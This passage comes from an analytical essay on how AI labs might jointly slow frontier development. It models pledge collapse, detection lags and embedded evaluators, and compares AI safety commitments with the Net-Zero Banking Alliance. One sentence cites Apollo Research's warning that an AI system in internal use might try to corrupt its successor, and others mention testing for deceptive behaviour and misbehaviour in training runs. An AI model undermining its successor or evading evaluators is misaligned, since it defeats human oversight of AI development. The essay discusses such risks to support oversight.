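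He proposed trying both. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the angry response from China's commerce ministry. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, a news feature with the same title as the employees' statement, quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

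The two aims conflict. Chip controls reduce *r*, but a government that sees a slowdown plan as part of an effort to contain it has less reason to trust offers of joint restraint. Some cooperation has survived. Amodei welcomed White House steps in September towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline could help both governments learn about accidents, but it would not commit either to slowing down.

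Critics disagree about whether the argument allows too much slowing or too little. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump, who told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. On this view, a country shouldn't give up any of its lead. But if racing is dangerous, keeping the whole lead has a downside too, and six months of extra safety work might be worth more than finishing six months earlier. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to restrain China.

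Lifland thinks a lead of this size is far too short, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence will take many years. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume at the slowest pace that kept it ahead. The United States would be moving first, and its lead limits how long it could wait for China to respond. With a six-month lead, a three-month pause would leave it three months ahead if the talks failed.

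Others question whether a single number can describe the lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the United States must lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a small advantage in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy and engineering talent. A country could be six months ahead in its best model but behind in using AI. *L* would then differ for cyberattacks, weapons research and economic growth, and the shortest lead would limit the slowdown only if losing it were dangerous.

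Amodei also runs one of the companies whose lead is in question. A lab that wants to keep racing can justify that by claiming its lead is small, and one that wants tighter chip controls can point to how fast China is catching up. If a pledge lets its members speed up when an outsider gets close, someone other than the members should measure the gap.

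## Raising the cost of breach and protecting labs that comply

A lab that breaks a pledge loses nothing unless somebody finds out. The cost of abandoning, *c*, is therefore roughly the chance of detection times the penalty. Suppose that *b*, the loss to a lab still keeping the pledge when it collapses, is 1, and that a lab caught breaching loses 0.8 in fines, contracts and reputation. The tipping point, 1 − *c*/*b*, then depends on how often breaches are detected.

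| Chance of detection | Cost of abandoning (*c*) | Tipping point (θ*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If detection stayed at 0.25, the organisers would have to triple the penalty to 2.4 to lower the tipping point to 0.4. Few voluntary bodies can threaten a penalty that large, so it is usually easier to start by improving detection.

Detection matters less when a lab can leave openly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its unconditional duty to pause. A lab will choose between breaching secretly and leaving openly based on which carries the smaller penalty. If the penalty for leaving openly is 0.3, better detection cannot raise *c* above 0.3 or bring the tipping point below 0.7.

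The formula also assumes that a lab is penalized for leaving even if the pledge collapses. Customers and employees may not punish one lab for something every lab did. If labs are penalized only for leaving a pledge that survives, the expected penalty at the tipping point is θ* × *c*, and the formula becomes θ* = *b*/(*b* + *c*). With *c* at 0.6, the tipping point is about 0.63 instead of 0.4. A court can fine every lab that broke the rules, however many did, which is a good reason to prefer a legal penalty to a reputational one of the same size.

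### Why hidden progress undermines pacing

Detection also has to be quick. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model of pacing to firms that can see only each other's deployed models, which trail the internal ones by a fixed lag. If two firms are pacing and one secretly starts to race, its rival sees nothing unusual and keeps pacing until the lag has passed. By then, the cheating firm has a lead that it can keep. If the lag is six months and safety research advances at half the speed of unrestrained development, that lead equals three months of full-speed work.

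How long a lag pacing can survive depends on the danger. Take the earlier example, in which racing raises a lab's profits at 40 per cent a year, a rival's racing lowers them at 30 per cent, and safety research moves at half speed. If labs discount future profits at 20 per cent a year and the hazard is constant above the safety threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits:

| Hazard from racing, per year | Longest lag at which joint pacing can hold |
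|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing fails even without a lag |
| 6% | About 5 months |
| 8% | About 16 months |
| 10% | About 28 months |
| 20% or more | Any lag |

Secrecy therefore does the most damage when labs think the danger is barely large enough to justify slowing down. Removing the lag doesn't guarantee restraint, because joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model.

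The model probably understates the problem, because it includes danger only from deployed AI systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a system is in internal use, for example if it tries to corrupt its successor. Apollo, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, adds that tests on the finished system could not have caught the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development.

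### Evaluators inside the labs

Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten the lag. The idea comes from banking, where government examiners often work inside the largest banks. Amodei cited this precedent in September when he committed Anthropic to the practice. The evaluators are to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them.

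The work began within weeks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can't veto their findings. Anthropic can require them to remove sensitive information in categories set beforehand, but it decides what falls into those categories.

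OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the terms of a four-month pilot, the longest with a stated length.

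| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Access | Similar to that of the company's own risk assessors | Limited to what the agreed questions require |
| Redactions | Anthropic decides what falls into set categories | OpenAI may request them, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their limited access falls short of that promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still widen the access. If it doesn't, it will have kept the name of a pledge while weakening what the pledge requires, which is hard for outsiders to spot unless someone compares the terms.

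Google and Meta also have some experience of this. Earlier in the year, they, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But that assessment lasted one month, and pacing needs continuous observation.

#### What inside access has revealed so far

Anthropic's risk report in August covered the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had access to private data, without which it could hardly have reached this conclusion.

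The review appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it covered. In the example above, a lag that long would nearly reach the limit for labs that put the hazard at 6 per cent. An evaluator who works inside a lab but publishes months later shortens the lag less than expected. For pacing, a brief monthly statement on whether the lab is within its agreed limits would probably help more than a thorough report twice a year.

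Readers also had to take much of METR's work on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that most of the evidence METR found most informative had been redacted by Anthropic, which said the material could help other developers move faster. When a British parliamentary committee asked why, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined in a letter of 4 December to provide the missing material and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify.

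Anthropic has a point, since publishing the methods behind faster research could speed up the race that evaluators are meant to restrain. Rivals mostly need the evaluator's conclusion, and even with the redactions, they learned from METR that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But without the evidence, rivals have only the evaluator's reputation to judge the conclusion by.

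Apollo's agreement with OpenAI handles one part of this well by letting OpenAI keep information secret without letting it hide that it is doing so. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

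#### Who pays the evaluator, and who can dismiss it

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its employees have social ties to people at the labs, and it works from a research centre that also hosts lab employees. Above all, Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

This objection is strong against the claim that evaluators can stop a lab from doing something dangerous, but weaker against the claim that they can detect a breach. Rivals would see a lab dismiss its evaluators, so the dismissal would turn a hidden breach into an open one. Whether that deters the lab depends on how much an open breach would hurt it.

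Legal authority isn't enough either. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review (Barr, 2023). Examiners had found many of the problems, but neither the bank nor its supervisors fixed them in time. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedding evaluators in an AI lab may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the lab's decisions.

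Funding independent evaluation is a further difficulty. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

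Pollution control offers good evidence for that view. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors regularly reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show how much the funding alone mattered, but labs could adopt all of them. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose its own ideas for government support by 15 December, covering who should pay evaluators and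 how to keep them independent.

### Why a pledge that survives a test may not stay safe

Labs reconsider a pledge each time a rival releases a model or an evaluator publishes a report. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007) model this kind of repeated decision in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, where players can attack a regime many times and gather new private information as they go.

When a regime survives an attack, everyone learns that it was stronger than the tipping point for that attack. Players who had privately thought it weaker must revise their view, and they know that others have done the same. Without new information, nobody has a reason to attack again.

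Suppose that leaving a pledge hurts a lab half as much as being caught in its collapse. Labs' private estimates of the pledge's strength have an error of 0.15, and a public report with an error of 0.3 puts the strength at 0.7. The tipping point is then about 0.2, as in the earlier example with the same numbers. If the pledge survives a first scare, every lab knows that the pledge's strength is above 0.2.

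Suppose the labs learn more about one another over the next year, and their private errors shrink to 0.05. They then rely less on the reassuring public report, and the pledge can again collapse because the labs expect one another to leave, provided its strength is below about 0.44. A pledge with a strength of 0.35 would survive the first scare but could collapse in the second, even though its strength and the penalty were the same. It could also survive, because "all keep" is still an equilibrium. If the errors had shrunk only to 0.10, a second run would not have been possible.

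Angeletos and colleagues conclude that periods in which no attack can happen may alternate with periods in which a large one can. The strength of the regime helps to predict whether it will survive in the end, but not when the attacks will come. After a quiet year, organisers therefore know that a pledge has withstood the pressure it has faced so far, but they know little about whether it will withstand the next attack. The risk is greatest after labs have learned a lot privately, for example when a new generation of models is in training or senior staff have moved between companies.

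### Turning promises into legal duties

Several governments have now set legal penalties for failing to follow practices that labs used to promise voluntarily. The American state laws below apply mainly to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European rules apply to providers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in the EU.

| Law | Main duties | When they bind |
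|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
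| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Since August 2025; the European Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York has already opened registration. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes Illinois's audit rule as the first of its kind in any state.

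The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. A company that signs it can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, while one that refuses must show this another way. When the code opened for signature in 2025, Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. This is a useful design for a pledge because both companies still have to obey the Act, including the parts covered by chapters they didn't sign.

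California's law does the most to penalize hidden breaches. It requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and bars them from making materially false statements about their compliance. This turns a company's public promise into a duty that the state's attorney general can enforce.

However, the California law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for the law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy, a separate document, as voluntary. It rewrote that policy two months later, when the law was already in force. Requiring labs to keep their own promises may even encourage them to promise less, and the obvious remedy is to set a legal minimum.

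The American fines are also small. California can fine a lab up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A lab with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for these duties is the higher of €15 million and 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, which would be $600 million for the same lab. State fines alone barely change *c*. An official finding that a lab broke its word may change it more, because customers, insurers and people suing the company can use it.

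No federal law yet sets similar duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three main proposals that were before Congress as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
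| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Requires approval before release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside the labs, makes developers liable for some unintended actions of their models, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest towards the bank-examiner model, since a lab could not dismiss a government evaluator, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Amodei's outline for legislation, from late November, includes embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

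### How deposit insurance works without paying out

Penalties make leaving more expensive. Banking offers ways of making it safer to stay.

In Diamond's hundred-depositor bank, people run because anyone who waits may find the bank empty. If the government guarantees 1.813 to each depositor who waits, however many others withdraw, someone with no urgent need for money has no reason to take 1.28 early. Only the 25 people who need cash withdraw, the bank pays everybody as promised, and the guarantee costs the government nothing.

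To prevent a bank run, deposit insurance has to cover the depositors who might withdraw their money. About 94 per cent of deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were uninsured, mostly because they exceeded the legal limit of $250,000. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day. A protection scheme for labs would have a similar gap if it covered small developers but not the developers whose departure would end the pledge.

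A bank can also protect itself by suspending withdrawals. If it announces that it will pay only the first 25 people, it keeps enough assets to pay everyone else the promised amount later. Since a run can no longer empty the bank, nobody has a reason to join one, and the bank never has to turn away frightened customers. But the bank must know how many people really need to withdraw. If 35 do, suspension leaves ten of them without their money.

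### A legal floor and a coordinated halt

For labs, the nearest counterpart to deposit insurance is a legal minimum that binds every developer. Suppose a pledge requires twelve weeks of testing before release. A lab that keeps the pledge while its rivals drop all testing falls twelve weeks behind. If the law requires every lab to test for eight weeks, it falls at most four weeks behind. Measured in weeks, *b* drops from 12 to 4, and if *c* is worth 3 weeks, the tipping point falls from 0.75 to 0.25.

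The floor could also give labs an excuse to leave the pledge. A lab that cuts its testing from twelve weeks to eight can truthfully say that it obeys the law. If that reduces *c* from 3 to 1, the tipping point goes back up to 0.75 and the floor hasn't helped the pledge. The public would still get eight weeks of testing from every lab, which may well be worth more than a fragile promise of twelve. Amodei makes a related point about overlapping laws in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. He says a federal bill should be a floor and the states should be free to go further in most areas.

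A regulatory floor takes more work to maintain than a guarantee. Deposit insurance can go unused for years, whereas a regulator has to check continually that labs are meeting the minimum standard. A floor also binds only the developers a government can reach, so American labs would still be exposed to foreign competition.

The counterpart of suspension would be a coordinated halt, in which a regulator could freeze new frontier releases at every lab for, say, 30 days after one of them broke a pledge. That lab would win no customers during the freeze, and the others could find out what had happened before deciding whether to follow. As with suspension, the power might deter labs from breaking their pledges even if no one ever used it.

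Labs can't create this protection by themselves, because the organisers of a pledge don't control anybody's computers the way a bank controls its vault. The federal proposals to block dangerous models come closer, although blocking one model is different from stopping all the labs at once. To do that, a regulator would have to exempt security fixes, which are the equivalent of withdrawals by depositors who really need the cash. It would also have to impose the halt without warning, because labs that saw one coming would rush to release their models first.

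### When protection makes labs careless

Protecting people against a loss can weaken their motive to avoid it, which economists call moral hazard. Depositors with insurance have little reason to care how their bank invests, so the bank can take more risks. In *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?*, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002) studied 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that those with explicit deposit insurance tended to have more banking crises, especially where bank regulation and other institutions were weak. Insurance that prevents runs in a model can therefore make banks less safe if nobody supervises them.

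A lab might respond in the same way to a promise of compensation. If a government paid any signatory that lost business to a less careful rival, labs would have a reason to blame ordinary commercial failures on their rivals' conduct, and less reason to check whether those rivals could be trusted before signing. The payment should therefore go only to labs that an outside evaluator has found in compliance, and cover only part of the loss. It should stop when a lab leaves, because protecting those who leave makes a collapse more likely, as the earlier example of lenders and collateral showed.

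Protection from lawsuits would be a riskier reward. If a government offered labs immunity from damage claims for following the rules, many would probably sign up, but they would then have little reason to guard against dangers the rules had missed. In the same passage, Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability for failing to take reasonable care.

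### Competition law

Rivals that agree to slow down together may also be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to restrict output, courts usually rule the agreement illegal without weighing its benefits, and a pact to delay new models closely resembles such an agreement. A guilty company can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, individuals can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

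Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Informal government approval, even from a president, would also give little protection to an agreement between labs on speed. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Court held that oil companies had no immunity even though officials had known about their scheme and tolerated it.

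The antitrust risk varies with the pledge. Courts are much more lenient toward shared test methods and technical standards, as long as these don't exclude competitors. Competition law therefore causes the most trouble for pacing, which requires coordination, and the least for pledges that labs could keep without much of it. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

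Even announcing a conditional pause could create legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission treats an invitation to collude as unfair competition, even when the invitation is public. In 2006 it acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, after the company's chief executive used a call with investors to set out terms for ending price competition with its main rival. A lab would need legal advice before offering to extend its pause if two named competitors joined in. Tying the extension to evidence about danger, or to a rule that a government had approved, would be safer.

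Labs may jointly lobby for a limit on the pace of AI development that they could not lawfully agree among themselves, because American courts protect petitions to the government. A law that imposed the limit on each lab would make an agreement unnecessary. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against competition claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. No one has tested whether an agreement on the pace of AI development would qualify.

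Embedded evaluators could also reduce the legal risk. If labs compared training schedules directly, they would be exchanging the information a cartel needs. An evaluator could instead tell each lab only whether the others were within the agreed limits.

Labs could still abuse an exemption. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics such as Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz expect government intervention to protect the profits of established firms. Six leading labs allowed to slow down together would have an interest in slowing down newcomers too. A narrow exemption could require them to publish the agreement, admit any developer that meets its safety terms, and exclude prices from it. The exemption should also expire after a year or two unless the government renews it.

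## Checking the model against pledges that held or failed

The coordination model makes three predictions about past pledges. A pledge should last a long time with few departures and then lose many members close together, since each exit makes the next more likely. Losing one large member should do more damage than losing several small ones. And some pledges should collapse even though they could have survived if their members had expected one another to stay.

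There are three simpler alternatives to the model's explanation. A political shock may affect all the members at once, companies may stop complying where nobody checks, or they may keep a promise only while doing so requires no sacrifice.

| Explanation | What outsiders would see | Who abandons the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Long calm, then many exits close together | Members with no new problem of their own, after others have left |
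| Common shock | Many exits close together | Members that the shock reaches, whatever the others do |
| Hidden drift | Few or no exits | Members whose conduct is hard to check |
| Cheap promise | Good compliance until the duty starts to cost something | Each member when its own costs rise |

Either a run or a common shock could produce clustered exits, so the clustering doesn't show which one happened. Looking at members the shock did not reach is more useful.

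### What AI companies did after promising

Sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, most of them in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checks each company against what it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A zero means the team found too little public evidence, so a company that kept its word in private would score the same as one that broke it.

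The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.

The scores for individual promises varied even more. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but the company scores it describes are too low to produce that figure.)

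This pattern mostly fits the explanation that companies keep the promises that cost them little. An exception is the promise to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. It is fairly cheap to keep and works better with publicity, yet companies averaged only 34 per cent on it, and eight scored zero. Neglect may explain that better than cost does. The low score for securing model weights may partly reflect secrecy, since companies have a good reason not to describe their security in detail.

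Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other companies. Regular contact may have helped them trust one another, but they were also the largest developers, with more staff to write reports. The study has no earlier scores for comparison, so it can't show whether the pledge changed any company's behaviour.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they had a deadline. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gave the sixteen signatories until the Paris summit of 10 February 2025 to publish their frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the promise to publish required nothing new of them. Naver followed in August 2024. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published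 in the first ten days of February 2025, though xAI's framework was a draft.

By December 2025, ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on devices. Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing that counted as a framework. Magic and Nvidia, two of the four companies that joined later, had also published frameworks, for a total of twelve.

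Publishing a framework is a weak test of whether a company kept its pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged soon after the deadline that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly met every part of the commitment. It gave six of them an F and none higher than a B−. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54 per cent, so most could have done much better by copying what others already did.

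The missing frameworks did not lead the other ten companies to withdraw theirs. The pledge survived although six of sixteen signatories had not fully kept it, which suggests a strength above 0.38 in the model. But the companies may have kept their frameworks public only because doing so takes little effort. The record since January 2026 can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because California now requires large developers to publish frameworks.

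#### Three promises that slipped

xAI's draft applied only to unspecified future models, and the company promised a revised version within three months. The date, 10 May 2025, passed without any announcement. xAI published the final version in August.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety documentation that normally accompanies a new model. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, and it published a short first document about three weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them.

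OpenAI's promise to give safety research a fifth of the computing power it had secured would have cost much more to keep. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the safety team, that the researchers never got that much and that the company had repeatedly turned down their requests. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team, saying it was integrating the work more closely into the rest of its research.

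Neither Google nor OpenAI blamed a rival. Outsiders could see at once that xAI's framework and Google's documentation were late, but they learned about the shortfall in OpenAI's promised computing power only because people talked to a journalist ten months after the promise. This is consistent with hidden drift, since nothing in the public record would have revealed the shortfall sooner.

#### Keeping the document and loosening the duty

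The newest independent scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June and the companies' answers to a survey. The published grades are averages, and the institute keeps the individual ones confidential. The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so its grades are best read as the judgement of a critical panel.

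In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute's summary gives the three leaders B+, B− and B− for sharing information, but D+, D+ and D for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity.

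The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger level, and that some cited competitors. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reported that seven months earlier, all four companies' frameworks had included conditions for halting development. Several companies had already qualified those conditions by then. The companies kept publishing and expanding their frameworks while they loosened the most demanding commitment in them.

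| Promise | What keeping it takes | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | Little, and it helps sales | All 16 White House signatories |
| Publish a safety framework | Staff time and some embarrassment | 10 of the 16 original Seoul signatories by December 2025 |
| Share non-public information with government | Some loss of control | 2 of 16 White House signatories |
| Give safety research a fifth of computing power | Less computing power for products | OpenAI reportedly fell short |
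| Pause alone near a danger level | Possibly the company's lead | Four leading companies weakened or voided it |

The retreat from pausing resembled a run in one respect, because companies pointed to what their rivals might do, but it was slow. OpenAI announced its clause about rivals in April 2025, and Anthropic dropped its unconditional duty to pause ten months later. Over the same months, the companies' models were approaching the levels at which a pause might be required, so the promise was becoming harder for each company to keep, whatever the others did. The explanation that companies abandon promises once they become hard to keep would predict the same retreat even if no company had paid attention to the others.

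### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks' climate pledges left a clearer record, because banks joined and left on known dates. Members of the UN-sponsored Net-Zero Banking Alliance promised to align their lending and investment with net-zero emissions by 2050, and had to set interim targets within 18 months of joining. At one point the alliance had 138 members with over 40 per cent of the world's banking assets, according to *Business as usual* by Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez.

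| Date | Event | Members |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Launch | 43 |
| October 2024 | Last count before the American election | 144 |
| 6 December 2024 to 7 January 2025 | The six largest American banks leave | |
| January 2025 | Canada's six largest banks leave | |
| 15 April 2025 | The alliance makes its main requirements optional | Just over 120 |
| July to 7 August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave | 126 in early August |
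| 27 August 2025 | The alliance pauses its work and calls a vote on its future | |
| 3 October 2025 | The alliance closes | |

ClimaTalk's *Dropouts* gives the number of founders and dates the first American exit, by Goldman Sachs, to 6 December. Wells Fargo left on 20 December, Citigroup and Bank of America on 31 December, and Morgan Stanley on 2 January. JPMorgan followed on 7 January, according to Texas Scorecard. The membership counts for October and August come from *Barclays Joins Wall Street-Led Exodus From Net-Zero Alliance* (2025). All six of Canada's largest banks had left by the end of January, according to ESG Dive (2025), though some reports count only five Canadian exits. Five of Japan's six member banks also left.

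Two of the model's predictions fit well. The alliance grew for more than three and a half years, then lost its six largest American members in 32 days and closed within ten months of the first of these exits. The size of the departing members also seems to have mattered. Membership fell by only 18, or one eighth, between October and early August, but the banks that left included many of the world's largest. A sister group for asset managers suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the largest asset manager, left.

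#### A run or a common shock?

The American exits look mainly like the result of a common shock. In October 2023 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, began reviewing whether banks in the alliance were breaking a state law that bars public contracts with companies that boycott oil and gas. After Wells Fargo left, Paxton closed its review and called on the other banks to leave too. Once they had, he said he would close their reviews as well. A group of states was also investigating all six banks for possible breaches of competition or consumer law, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Skrmetti and Coalition Score Victory for Consumer Choice*.

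These banks were rewarded for leaving, so the cost of abandoning, *c*, was probably negative. That puts the tipping point, 1 − *c*/*b*, above 1, which no pledge is strong enough to survive. The banks had a reason to leave even if they weren't worried about one another.

State pressure alone can't explain the timing, since the banks stayed for fourteen months after the Texas review began. Donald Trump's election in November 2024 added the prospect of a hostile federal government. It was also the kind of public signal that can start a run, so the shock and the run would have begun at the same time.

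The European exits are a better test of the model, because these banks faced less direct American pressure. Barclays's stated reason fits the model. Banking Dive reported the bank as saying that, with most global banks gone, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition". HSBC's *Statement on the Net Zero Banking Alliance* (2025) and the announcement by UBS (2025) also mention that global peers had left.

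But all three banks do a lot of business in the United States. Insurance Journal (2025) reported, citing one unnamed source, that large EU banks with American business were worried about accusations of an anti-oil bias. A bank that gave in to political pressure would probably rather say it left because its rivals had than admit it. HSBC and UBS also said that the alliance had already served its main purpose for them by helping them set their first targets. Neither theory easily explains the delay, since European banks could have followed in January, as the Canadians did, whether they feared being left alone or feared political pressure from Washington.

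Share prices offer evidence that doesn't depend on what banks said. Hartanto et al. studied 102 listed banks from December 2024 to August 2025. Banks that left saw no unusual change in their share price on average, but on several exit dates the shares of members that stayed did worse than expected. This is the best evidence for a run, because it suggests that each departure made staying more expensive, as the model requires. Investors also tended to react more favourably when an American bank left, which supports the political explanation for those exits.

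The alliance's decision to loosen its rules also helps to distinguish between the explanations. In April 2025, 90 per cent of its members voted to replace "shall" with "recommended" in the rules on setting targets, according to Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*. If members had been leaving because the duties were too heavy, this should have slowed the exits, but HSBC left within three months, and Barclays and UBS soon afterwards. Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable lending, left because the new rules were too weak. For the large banks, the problem was probably membership itself, either because of politics or because the group had lost its standing.

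The old duties hadn't changed lending much anyway. Sastry and colleagues used European credit records to compare members with other banks. Members cut lending to the sectors they had targeted by about 20 per cent, but non-members' lending followed a similar trend. The researchers could rule out that the pledge had reduced members' lending to firms in those sectors by more than 2.6 per cent. Joining raised a bank's environmental and social rating by 0.6 points out of 10. For several years, members gained some reputation without giving up much business, and the largest left when membership became a liability.

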